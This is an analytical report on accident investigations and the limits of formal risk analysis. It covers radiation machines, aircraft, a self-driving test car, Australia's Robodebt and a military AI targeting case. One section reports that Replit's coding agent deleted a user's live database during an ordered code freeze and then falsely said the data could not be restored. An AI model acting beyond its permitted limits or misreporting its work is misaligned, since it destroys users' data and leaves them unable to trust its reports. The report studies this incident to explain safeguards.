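People may behave differently when they know somebody is recording them. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend described surgical students who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally during AI-based training. In Thailand, the observers changed the situation on purpose when they rewrote the referral rule. This was good for patients, but the researchers could no longer observe what would have happened in the clinics without them.

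Some changes are too small to notice by watching. The fall in Poland amounts to one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17 colonoscopies, and a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't know it. Asking doctors would not help much either. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals in which 40% of the doctors who answered a survey about the AI thought it had made no difference to their detection rate, although the average rate at their hospitals had risen from 50.7% to 54.9%.

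The researchers could attribute that rise to AI with some confidence because the rate slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 comparison sites without the devices. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, randomly chose which facilities received them. The Polish study had no comparison group. The suspension of screening affected the whole country, so a few centres without AI could have shown whether detection fell there as well.

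The invented hospital could study its emergency doctors' phone calls to the radiologist in the same way. It would have to start counting the calls before the CT tool arrived and find a similar hospital without the tool that was willing to count them too. If calls fell by half at the first hospital and stayed level at the second, the tool would be the likely cause. If nobody counted before launch, the hospital would have to rely on doctors' memories of how often they used to call.

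## Accident investigations: what the formal risk analysis had assumed

Few organizations count telephone calls before they know the count will matter. After some accidents, however, investigators can make a similar comparison between what the risk analysis assumed and what people were doing at the time, because the people responsible for the system had already put the analysis in writing.

Accident investigations show what the formal risk analysis had assumed in three cases: accidents with a radiation machine in the 1980s, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and a midair collision near Washington in 2025. These cases show how risk analyses fail, but they are not evidence of how AI fails because none of them involved machine learning.

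Accident investigations also provide a test of the popular claim that organizations usually know about the risks before a disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks were "well-known beforehand" in catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Challenger, which people wrongly think of as freak accidents, but that social, political and economic factors kept organizations from acting on them. If this is generally true, better risk analysis would prevent few disasters, because organizations would already know about most of the hazards behind them and have failed to act.

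### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. In six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, patients received massive overdoses, and some died.

The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it hit a target with a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could hit the patient directly. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent such mistakes. On the Therac-25,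 AECL left much of this work to software.

In March 1983, AECL produced a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that the computer could go wrong only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as stray particles. AECL gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's report did not justify either number.

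If 10⁻¹¹ was the chance per treatment and each of the eleven machines treated 30 patients a day, 250 days a year, hospitals would expect such a failure less than once in a million years. But the number covered only the causes AECL had included. If the omitted programming errors had a one-in-a-million chance of selecting the wrong energy, the true probability would be about 100,000 times AECL's figure. Programming errors in how different tasks shared data did play an important part in the accidents.

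AECL had written the exclusion down, so a reader could find this gap without knowing anything about hospitals. A current language model would very probably object to the exclusion.

The operators' habits were harder to foresee. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After the less serious kind of fault, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing the P key. One operator testified that messages were common and mostly unrelated to patient safety. During training, she had learned that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

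At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, which was standard practice, and the machine paused again with the same message. After the fifth pause, the machine shut down and the operator called a technician, who found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, 65 to 85 times a typical treatment dose.

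Operators got into the habit of pressing P later. When AECL wrote its fault tree, the commercial machine had been available for only a few months, and operators had hardly had time to form habits. An analyst could still have predicted this one from the design, because people are likely to press the key when harmless alarms are frequent and a single key restarts the machine.

AECL also failed to heed several warnings. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers replied that it could not. In November 1985, the Canadian regulator asked AECL for several changes, including making the machine shut down fully, rather than pause, after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three. In February 1986, it told a clinic in Yakima,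 Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in the next two months. Having a near-zero probability on record probably made such warnings easier to dismiss.

AECL's later analysis included software errors. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner's paper, says that AECL gave every software event the same "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The analysis still led AECL to add hardware locks that did not depend on the computer. These would protect patients even if the failure rate was wrong, and regardless of the operators' habits.

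### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. As first delivered, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

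The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the analysis that Boeing had made for certification. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of its assumptions about an unintended movement of the controls:

- Pilots would readily recognize it and could counteract it with the normal controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve the extra force on the control column.
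- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Boeing classified the hazard as "major", meaning it was unlikely and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The classes "hazardous" and "catastrophic" were more serious.

Pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator, where Boeing imitated MCAS by making the tail surface move. The pilots saw the nose drop and felt the control column become heavier, but Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, this reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

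Three crews faced this combination, and they responded in different ways:

- On the Lion Air flight before the accident, the crew countered several movements and then switched off the electric power to the tail adjustment. The captain switched it on again, the problem returned, and he switched it off for good. They completed the flight by adjusting the tail by hand.
- On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully at the end.
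- The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and used them, but the aircraft remained nose-heavy. The flight data suggest that the power was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB concluded that none of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The assumption that pilots would turn to the procedure was partly correct, because the Ethiopian crew did use the right switches, but their aircraft still crashed.

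Boeing's assumptions for flight controls were the same on all its models and were consistent with official rules and guidance. They described a trained pilot in any cockpit rather than a particular crew trying to make sense of several alarms just after take-off.

Boundary exclusion is the closest match among the five ways a hazard can escape an analysis, although Boeing left out part of the cockpit, not another organization. Crews had also not yet faced this failure, so there was no existing practice to observe. A capable model with the design documents could have worked out that the false reading would trigger the other alarms and suggested adding them to the simulator test. Somebody would still have had to run the test to find out what pilots would do.

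The analysis also left out the commercial circumstances in which Boeing produced it. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning MCAS. They add that Boeing presented the system's successful use on a military tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. A hospital does something similar when it relies on another hospital's experience with the same product. The NTSB's 2019 review focused on assumptions and test methods, so it does not show how much the pressure mattered.

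### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave Congress the full analysis from the agency's final report.

In this case, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the formal risk analysis as a continuing process. The analysis drew on several databases and on software that flagged risky encounters, and it was supposed to include annual reviews of helicopter routes. The FAA could not produce records of any annual review of the Washington routes.

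One of these, Route 4, followed the Potomac River and passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on its normal path. The FAA said it had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the altitudes did so. Safety depended on "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

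This arrangement assumed that pilots who reported an aircraft in sight had seen it. One Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported an aircraft in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. The instructor in the accident helicopter answered so quickly that the board thought he probably had the same habit. Helicopters also often flew too high. On Route 4, 49% exceeded an altitude limit at least once (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The collision happened at about 278 feet.

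Controllers had their own reasons to rely on visual separation. Without it, they would have had to keep aircraft 1.5 miles apart laterally or 500 feet apart vertically, by making helicopters wait or sending airliners round again. The airport was also so busy that airliners arrived less than the agreed four miles apart about 40% of the time. The tower's operations manager said controllers would "just make it work", and to make room for departures they asked some arriving pilots to switch to runway 33, which took them over Route 4.

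On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once, although the tower had enough staff to separate the two jobs. Supervisors used to have to log when and why they combined the jobs, but the tower dropped this rule in 2023, and the log was no longer a reliable record of how often they did so.

### Thousands of recorded encounters

The board's final analysis counts 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which an aeroplane came within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4. In 348 of them, the distance was 500 feet or less. Other systems produced very different totals, partly because they counted different things.

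| What the system recorded | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Encounters within 1,000 feet on the two routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 |
| Encounters within 500 feet on the two routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Cockpit alerts telling pilots to climb or descend, within ten nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
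| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Near midair collisions in the Army's reporting systems | Before the accident | 0 |

The averages for the two routes imply about 62 months of data, although the period covers 86, so some months may be missing. Even so, the radar data recorded dozens of encounters a month. Someone who looked only at the Army's records would have seen no problem, because few pilots used its reporting systems.

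When investigators mapped the radar data, they found clusters of encounters in several places, including the area of the crash. Software programmed to count encounters by location could have flagged these clusters without any AI, and an analyst would have had several places to examine.

The FAA already had software that picked out individual encounters. It generated 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy describes their reviews as subjective and largely focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a very close pass could be within the rules. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* adds that reviewers considered each encounter separately, which would make it hard to see that encounters kept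 happening in the same places.

So the software detected events that people then set aside. The same article reports Homendy's concern that the FAA could discount some pilot reports because it uses AI to sort them, though she did not link AI to the accident. A program trained on the FAA's past classifications might also repeat the judgment that none of these encounters was a near collision.

Counts can show where aircraft come close, but not why. Nobody had documented pilots' habit of answering traffic warnings before looking for the other aircraft, although radio recordings contain a clue. A program could measure how long pilots take to answer and pick out replies that come too quickly for a proper search, but somebody would first have to suspect the habit or ask the pilots.

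The collision also followed warnings that the FAA had not acted on. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They renewed the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not adopt it or explain why. They also asked for "hotspot" warnings on the helicopter chart, which the FAA refused because the term applied to movements on the ground. In 2023, the regional approach control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but the request went no further because it was "too political".

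An automated warning would have gone to the same FAA whose data analysis and risk assessment, the board concluded, "failed to recognize and mitigate that risk" even though its own controllers had identified it. Better figures might have made the controllers' case harder to reject, or reached somebody else who could act. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were triggering collision alerts in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out. The FAA's process for handling local hazards did not require it to involve such operators, which is boundary exclusion in the usual sense.

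### Were the risks already known?

"Known" can mean that one employee suspected a problem, or that someone with the power to fix it had a clear warning. The three cases look different depending on which meaning applies.

| Accident | What people knew beforehand | Who had that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First Therac-25 overdose | The fault tree left out programming errors | AECL |
| Later Therac-25 overdoses | Patients had burns, and a regulator wanted design changes | Hospitals, the regulator and AECL |
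| First 737 MAX crash | Methods for predicting pilots' errors were poor | The FAA and the industry |
| Second 737 MAX crash | A false sensor reading could make the software push the nose down repeatedly | Boeing and the FAA |
| Washington collision | Route 4 was too close to the approach to runway 33 | Tower controllers and the FAA |

The claim by Kroll and colleagues fits Washington best, where controllers had identified the hazard, its location and a remedy. It also fits the later Therac-25 overdoses. Whether it fits the first overdose is more doubtful. AECL knew what it had left out, but other machines had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, and nobody had yet shown that the omission was dangerous.

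For the 737 MAX, the general weakness was known long before the first crash. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory" and called for better ways to check how people respond to failures, though this was much less specific than a warning about MCAS. Between the two crashes, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to turn off the stabilizer trim switches and leave them off, but this remedy was too weak to prevent the second crash.

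Kroll and colleagues give clearer examples, including Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a test that showed how vulnerable it was to rising interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose and it sold bonds at a loss.

Elsewhere, though, their paper gives explanations that fit the claim less well, because they involve hazards nobody had imagined. It lists limited imagination among the reasons organizations underestimate risk, and says designers would probably have redesigned a system if they had foreseen how it would fail. The paper is more convincing as a list of several ways organizations fail than as evidence that they mostly ignore known risks.

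A better analysis could have identified an important omission at both AECL and Boeing, while the FAA needed more for somebody to answer the controllers and explain any refusal. A company that spent its whole safety budget on either analysis or follow-up would have been badly prepared for at least one of these accidents.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once its outcome is known. Homendy told reporters that the Washington collision was "100% preventable", and Gizmodo reported 15,214 close encounters, 85 of them serious. These numbers look like an obvious warning after the accident, but in December 2024 an official could have pointed out that none of the encounters had ended in a collision.

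That reassurance would also have been weak. When an event has not happened in some period, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at 3 divided by the length of the period. The count appears to cover 39 months, so those months alone could not rule out a rate of 3 / 39 per month, or about 0.9 collisions a year. A longer period without a collision would lower the limit, but the official would still have had good reason to investigate, even without hindsight.

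Selection by outcome is a separate problem, because investigators search for old warnings after an accident, but nobody searches as hard in organizations that haven't had one. Suppose that one organization in 1,000 has a serious accident, and that investigators find an earlier warning in 90% of these cases. If 80% of the organizations without an accident also have such a warning on file, an organization with a warning has about a 1.1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, barely above the average. If only 10% of them have one, the chance is about 9 in 1,000. Accident reports provide the percentage of organizations with a warning among those that had an accident, but not among those that didn't.

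These cases cannot show how often formal risk analysis works, because when an analyst finds a hazard and an engineer removes it, there is no accident and usually no investigation. Even a very good method would have some famous failures if enough companies used it.

Two of the cases include a useful comparison. Related software faults in the Therac-20 injured nobody because its hardware locks stopped them. This is decent evidence that removing such locks was dangerous, and it doesn't require guessing what AECL's managers should have known. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. The fault was therefore survivable, but only with a response that Boeing could not take for granted.

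The quality of the evidence also varies. The two aviation cases have flight recorders and official reports. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Leveson and Turner had to rely on lawsuits, letters and government documents, and could not find out what training the programmer had. Their case is also unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas they write that most computer-related accidents have come from faulty requirements, such as those that left out conditions the software had to handle.

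Researchers could avoid much of the hindsight problem by collecting warnings before anyone knows the outcome. For example, Homendy said in January 2026 that airlines had told her they expected the next midair collision at Burbank, California, and that the FAA was not paying attention. The FAA replied that it had lowered the altitude of aircraft around nearby Van Nuys Airport that month to keep them further from Burbank's arrivals (Claims Journal, 2026). Without waiting for a collision, researchers could use radar data from before and after the change to check whether close encounters became rarer.

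## Accident investigations: AI and automated decisions in organizations

The Therac-25, the 737 MAX and the helicopter routes near Washington had formal risk analyses but no machine learning. Four other cases are closer to the systems that automated tools now have to assess: a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, a coding agent that deleted a live database, and a missile strike that hit a school after military staff reportedly relied too much on AI. The Australian scheme ran on fixed rules, but it took over decisions from staff much as AI systems now do.

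For each case, a reconstruction lists the hazards that an automated tool might have identified from a short description of the system. These lists are guesses, not the output of a real program, and hindsight probably makes them better than they would have been at the time. A current language model would also have the benefit of hindsight, because its training data almost certainly covers most of these accidents. The reconstructions therefore overstate what automated analysis would have found, so anything they still lack deserves attention.

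### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Reconstruction: from the description "automated driving system for test cars on mapped city streets, supervised by a trained operator", a tool might have listed these hazards:

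- The software fails to recognize a pedestrian, especially at night.
- Somebody crosses the road away from a crosswalk.
- The car brakes hard for an object that isn't there.
- The operator stops paying attention and takes over too late.
- A sensor fails.

As remedies, it would probably have suggested operator training and a camera facing the operator.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the first, second and fourth listed hazards occurred together. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it delayed braking for one second in case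 of a false alarm and did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The operator was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

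Uber already had both suggested remedies. Operators trained for at least three weeks, partly with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and a camera in each car filmed them at work. A tool that checked for a camera facing the operator would have correctly recorded one, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so only after a possible violation came to their attention.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate how common violations were. The 18 cases could have come from 36 checks, a violation rate of 50%, or from 1,800 checks, a rate of 1%. The operator in the crash had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had examined her videos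 before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave both jobs to one person, so it could put more cars on the road. This illustrates Woods's law of stretched systems. Having a colleague in the car had also made the operator less likely to neglect the job, for example by watching television. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

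| What the investigators found | What access would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The software ignored earlier positions after reclassifying an object | Design documents, or a test with somebody crossing mid-block |
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off during automated driving | Design documents |
| One operator did the work of two | The current rota, if the analyst looked again after the change |
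| Supervisors rarely watched the videos | Asking supervisors how many they had watched that month |
| Operators used phones while driving | The videos |
| There was no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan | An organization chart and a request for the plan |

None of this required exceptional insight, but nobody had watched the recordings that showed operators using their phones. Software could have done some of the monitoring. After the crash, Uber installed a system that detects when an operator looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and reports it to a supervisor.

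### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their income. The government began piloting it in 2015 and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

For years, staff had compared people's declared income with tax records, but they treated a difference only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. For Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little staff involvement as possible.

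Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. Unless the person supplied better information, the software spread the income evenly over the period. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. The annual total of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (an invented rate), the software calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, plus a 10% penalty, although the person owes nothing. Under the old process, one call to the employer would have shown when the job ended.

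In this reconstruction, the natural source for a description of the scheme would have been the proposal that went to Cabinet. The description might have read "an online system that compares declared income with tax records and asks people to explain differences". From that, a tool might have flagged mismatched employer names, errors in the tax data, letters sent to old addresses and people who struggle with online forms. The scheme did have trouble with names, addresses and online forms. But the proposal didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A capable model might still have generated the question of how a yearly figure becomes a fortnightly one, but the answer would have come from the department that had just left averaging out of the proposal.

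In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department kept raising the need for new legislation in January and February 2015, according to LSJ, but by early March the draft proposal said that none was necessary. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an official in the department developing the scheme who objected that nobody had tested it with policy experts, lawyers or outside groups. A colleague shared these reservations but felt pressed for time.

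This finding went unheeded, and deliberate deception made it harder to rediscover. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while preparing the proposal and another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people referred by the Royal Commission.

The Ombudsman's investigation shows that a human analyst can be misinformed even with far more access than a product description gives. The Ombudsman received a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, pressed for earlier advice and eventually got the 2014 opinion too. Officials explained that they had since addressed the lawyers' concerns by letting people correct the data. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. The Royal Commission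 found that the officials' explanation was untrue, because letting people correct the data had been part of the plan from the start. A program could probably have spotted this by comparing successive drafts, but only if somebody had supplied them.

| What the Royal Commission found | What access would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The old process relied on officers who checked each case | The old procedure, or a talk with those officers |
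| Lawyers had warned against averaging | The other department's legal files |
| Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact | The pilot results |
| People could not find payslips from years earlier | Recipients, welfare groups or the department's website |
| The expected savings depended on keeping people away from staff | Budget papers and the instructions for writing the letters |

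Some of these could be identified without secret documents. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months, but the scheme questioned income from about five years earlier. The pilot results were also easy to interpret. If 60% of people did not respond, the software would have to average income in roughly 520,000 of the planned reviews. The real share was higher. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 76% of the people in the online system, including some who had responded but only confirmed their annual total.

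The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

Australian officials now complete a risk form for new policies. The Department of Finance's *Completing the Risk Potential Assessment Tool* describes 21 questions, each requiring a rating from very low to very high and a written justification. Someone who would leave averaging out of a Cabinet paper could also leave it out of this form. A recommendation on the Robodebt Royal Commission's website is more promising because it would have the agency consult advocacy bodies about vulnerable people affected by each compliance programme. These groups don't depend on the department for information about what is happening. The Australian Council of Social Service described the errors from averaging in a letter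 to the minister in December 2016, almost three years before the government abandoned the practice.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the agent deleted the app's live database of business contacts. According to an interview with Replit's chief executive, partly reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built everything inside Replit, including the database, and had been working with the agent for nine days.

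In this reconstruction, a tool given the description "an agent that writes and runs web apps from plain-language instructions" might have listed insecure code, leaked passwords, deleted data, ignored instructions and users who trust inaccurate reports from the agent. It would probably have recommended backups, human approval for destructive commands and a separate database for testing. These risks and recommendations cover almost the whole accident.

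Replit's response closely matched those recommendations. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code.

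The most important hazard was therefore the agent's permission to change live data. A more reliable model would delete the wrong data less often, but an agent with no access to live data cannot delete it at all. An analyst could have found this hazard without watching anyone at work, by asking which database the agent could change.

Organizational context still mattered to whether the code freeze was enforced. In a software company, colleagues and technical locks usually enforce a freeze, but Lemkin's was an instruction in a conversation, with no lock to enforce it. According to the interview, "vibe coders", people who build software mainly by instructing an AI, may overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. Someone who has never worked with a separate test system may not know to ask for one, and the phrase "supports code freezes" in a product description would not show whether anything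 enforces them.

The agent also reported that it could not restore the data. That was wrong, as Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's report, he might have lost the data permanently.

No independent body appears to have investigated the incident. The public account comes mostly from Lemkin and Masad, who had opposite interests but agreed that the agent had deleted live data, so the deletion is fairly well established. The reason for it is much less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent's explanation included the phrase "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the agent had just been wrong about the backups. NDTV reports that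 Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, but a company that investigates its own product can choose what to publish.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, also reports that at least 123 children died.

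US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps staff work through possible targets. The strike soon became part of the argument about military AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had reported on the connection by late March, months before any findings leaked.

Reconstruction: for "software that combines intelligence and suggests targets, with human approval of every strike", a tool might have produced this list:

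- The software identifies a civilian building as a military one.
- The underlying intelligence is out of date.
- Staff approve suggestions without checking them properly.
- An enemy plants false information.
- Nobody is clearly accountable for a mistake.

Press reports suggest that the second and third happened, and perhaps the fifth. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarizes US reporting that cites American officials. The school's site had been listed as military years before, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

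Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. The officials and Palantir could both be right, since the software may have worked as designed while staff relied on it for a check that nobody had assigned to it. The radiotherapy experts who worked with Nair and colleagues gave their highest risk score to a very similar failure, in which people skip a check because they assume the system has done it.

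| Claim | How well supported | What access would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the school and killed more than 100 children | Consistent across the reports | – |
| The target information was years out of date | Unnamed officials, through the press | Recent satellite images |
| Analysts had recorded the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials, through the press | A search of both databases |
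| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials, through the press | Asking staff and Palantir, separately, whose job that was |
| Staff cuts contributed | Unnamed officials, through the press | Staffing records and interviews |
| Maven itself was at fault | Not established; Palantir says finding gaps in the intelligence was not its job | Maven's logs and specifications |

The Pentagon's investigation of the strike began in March and included interviews with service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. On 20 September, Erfan still described the review as unreleased.

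If the press reports are accurate, a capable model could have helped a great deal, because comparing an old database entry with a later note and a satellite image is tedious work that suits software well. But the model would have needed access to both systems, and whether to connect them was up to the organization.

### Software, staffing, authority and incentives

The four cases differ in how much of the trouble lay in the software.

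| Case | Software | Staffing | Authority | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Misclassified a pedestrian and delayed braking | One operator instead of two, with little supervision | No dedicated safety manager | Fewer people per car allowed more cars |
| Robodebt | Spread income evenly, as officials had specified | Officers no longer checked most cases | Officials set legal advice aside | Ministers wanted savings |
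| Replit | Deleted data and misreported the backups | Not established | The agent could change live data | Not established |
| Minab | Not established | Cuts, according to press reports | Apparently unclear who had to catch old data | Not established |

Each accident can have several causes, so adding up the columns does not show that the accidents were mostly organizational. In Tempe, any of several changes might have saved the woman. Uber's simulation of its September 2018 software showed the car braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash too. An incident database that allows only one main cause per accident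 would omit most of these factors.

In Robodebt, by contrast, the program did what officials had specified, so better software would have changed little. Officers had used the averaging sparingly, often with the agreement of the person concerned. Automation kept the calculation but removed these checks, which made the averaging far more harmful. Analysts who looked only at the new system would have had no reason to list the missing checks, since those belonged to the old one. Analysts can guard against this by asking what staff currently do that the new system will not.

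For the other three cases, the reconstructed lists include the main hazard in general terms but could not show whether the safeguards worked. Uber had a camera, but supervisors rarely watched its videos. Lemkin had a freeze that nothing enforced. Central Command reportedly had staff who counted on a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for. In each case, an analyst needed access to the organization or the system to answer the useful question of who or what would stop the accident on an ordinary day.

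A fair criticism of the NTSB's broadest conclusion, that Uber's problems all came from an "inadequate safety culture", is that investigators who look for organizational failings will always find some. The report did not compare Uber with developers that had similar cultures and no fatal crash. Its narrower findings, such as the unwatched videos and the removal of the second operator, don't depend on that conclusion.

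### What independent investigators add

The Tempe investigation shows why people's accounts need checking. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, but streaming records and in-car video contradicted this. She also said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, which the tablet's data contradicted. Without this evidence, the public might have blamed the crash on a badly designed tablet. Nobody has published comparable checks of the accounts of the Replit or Minab incidents.

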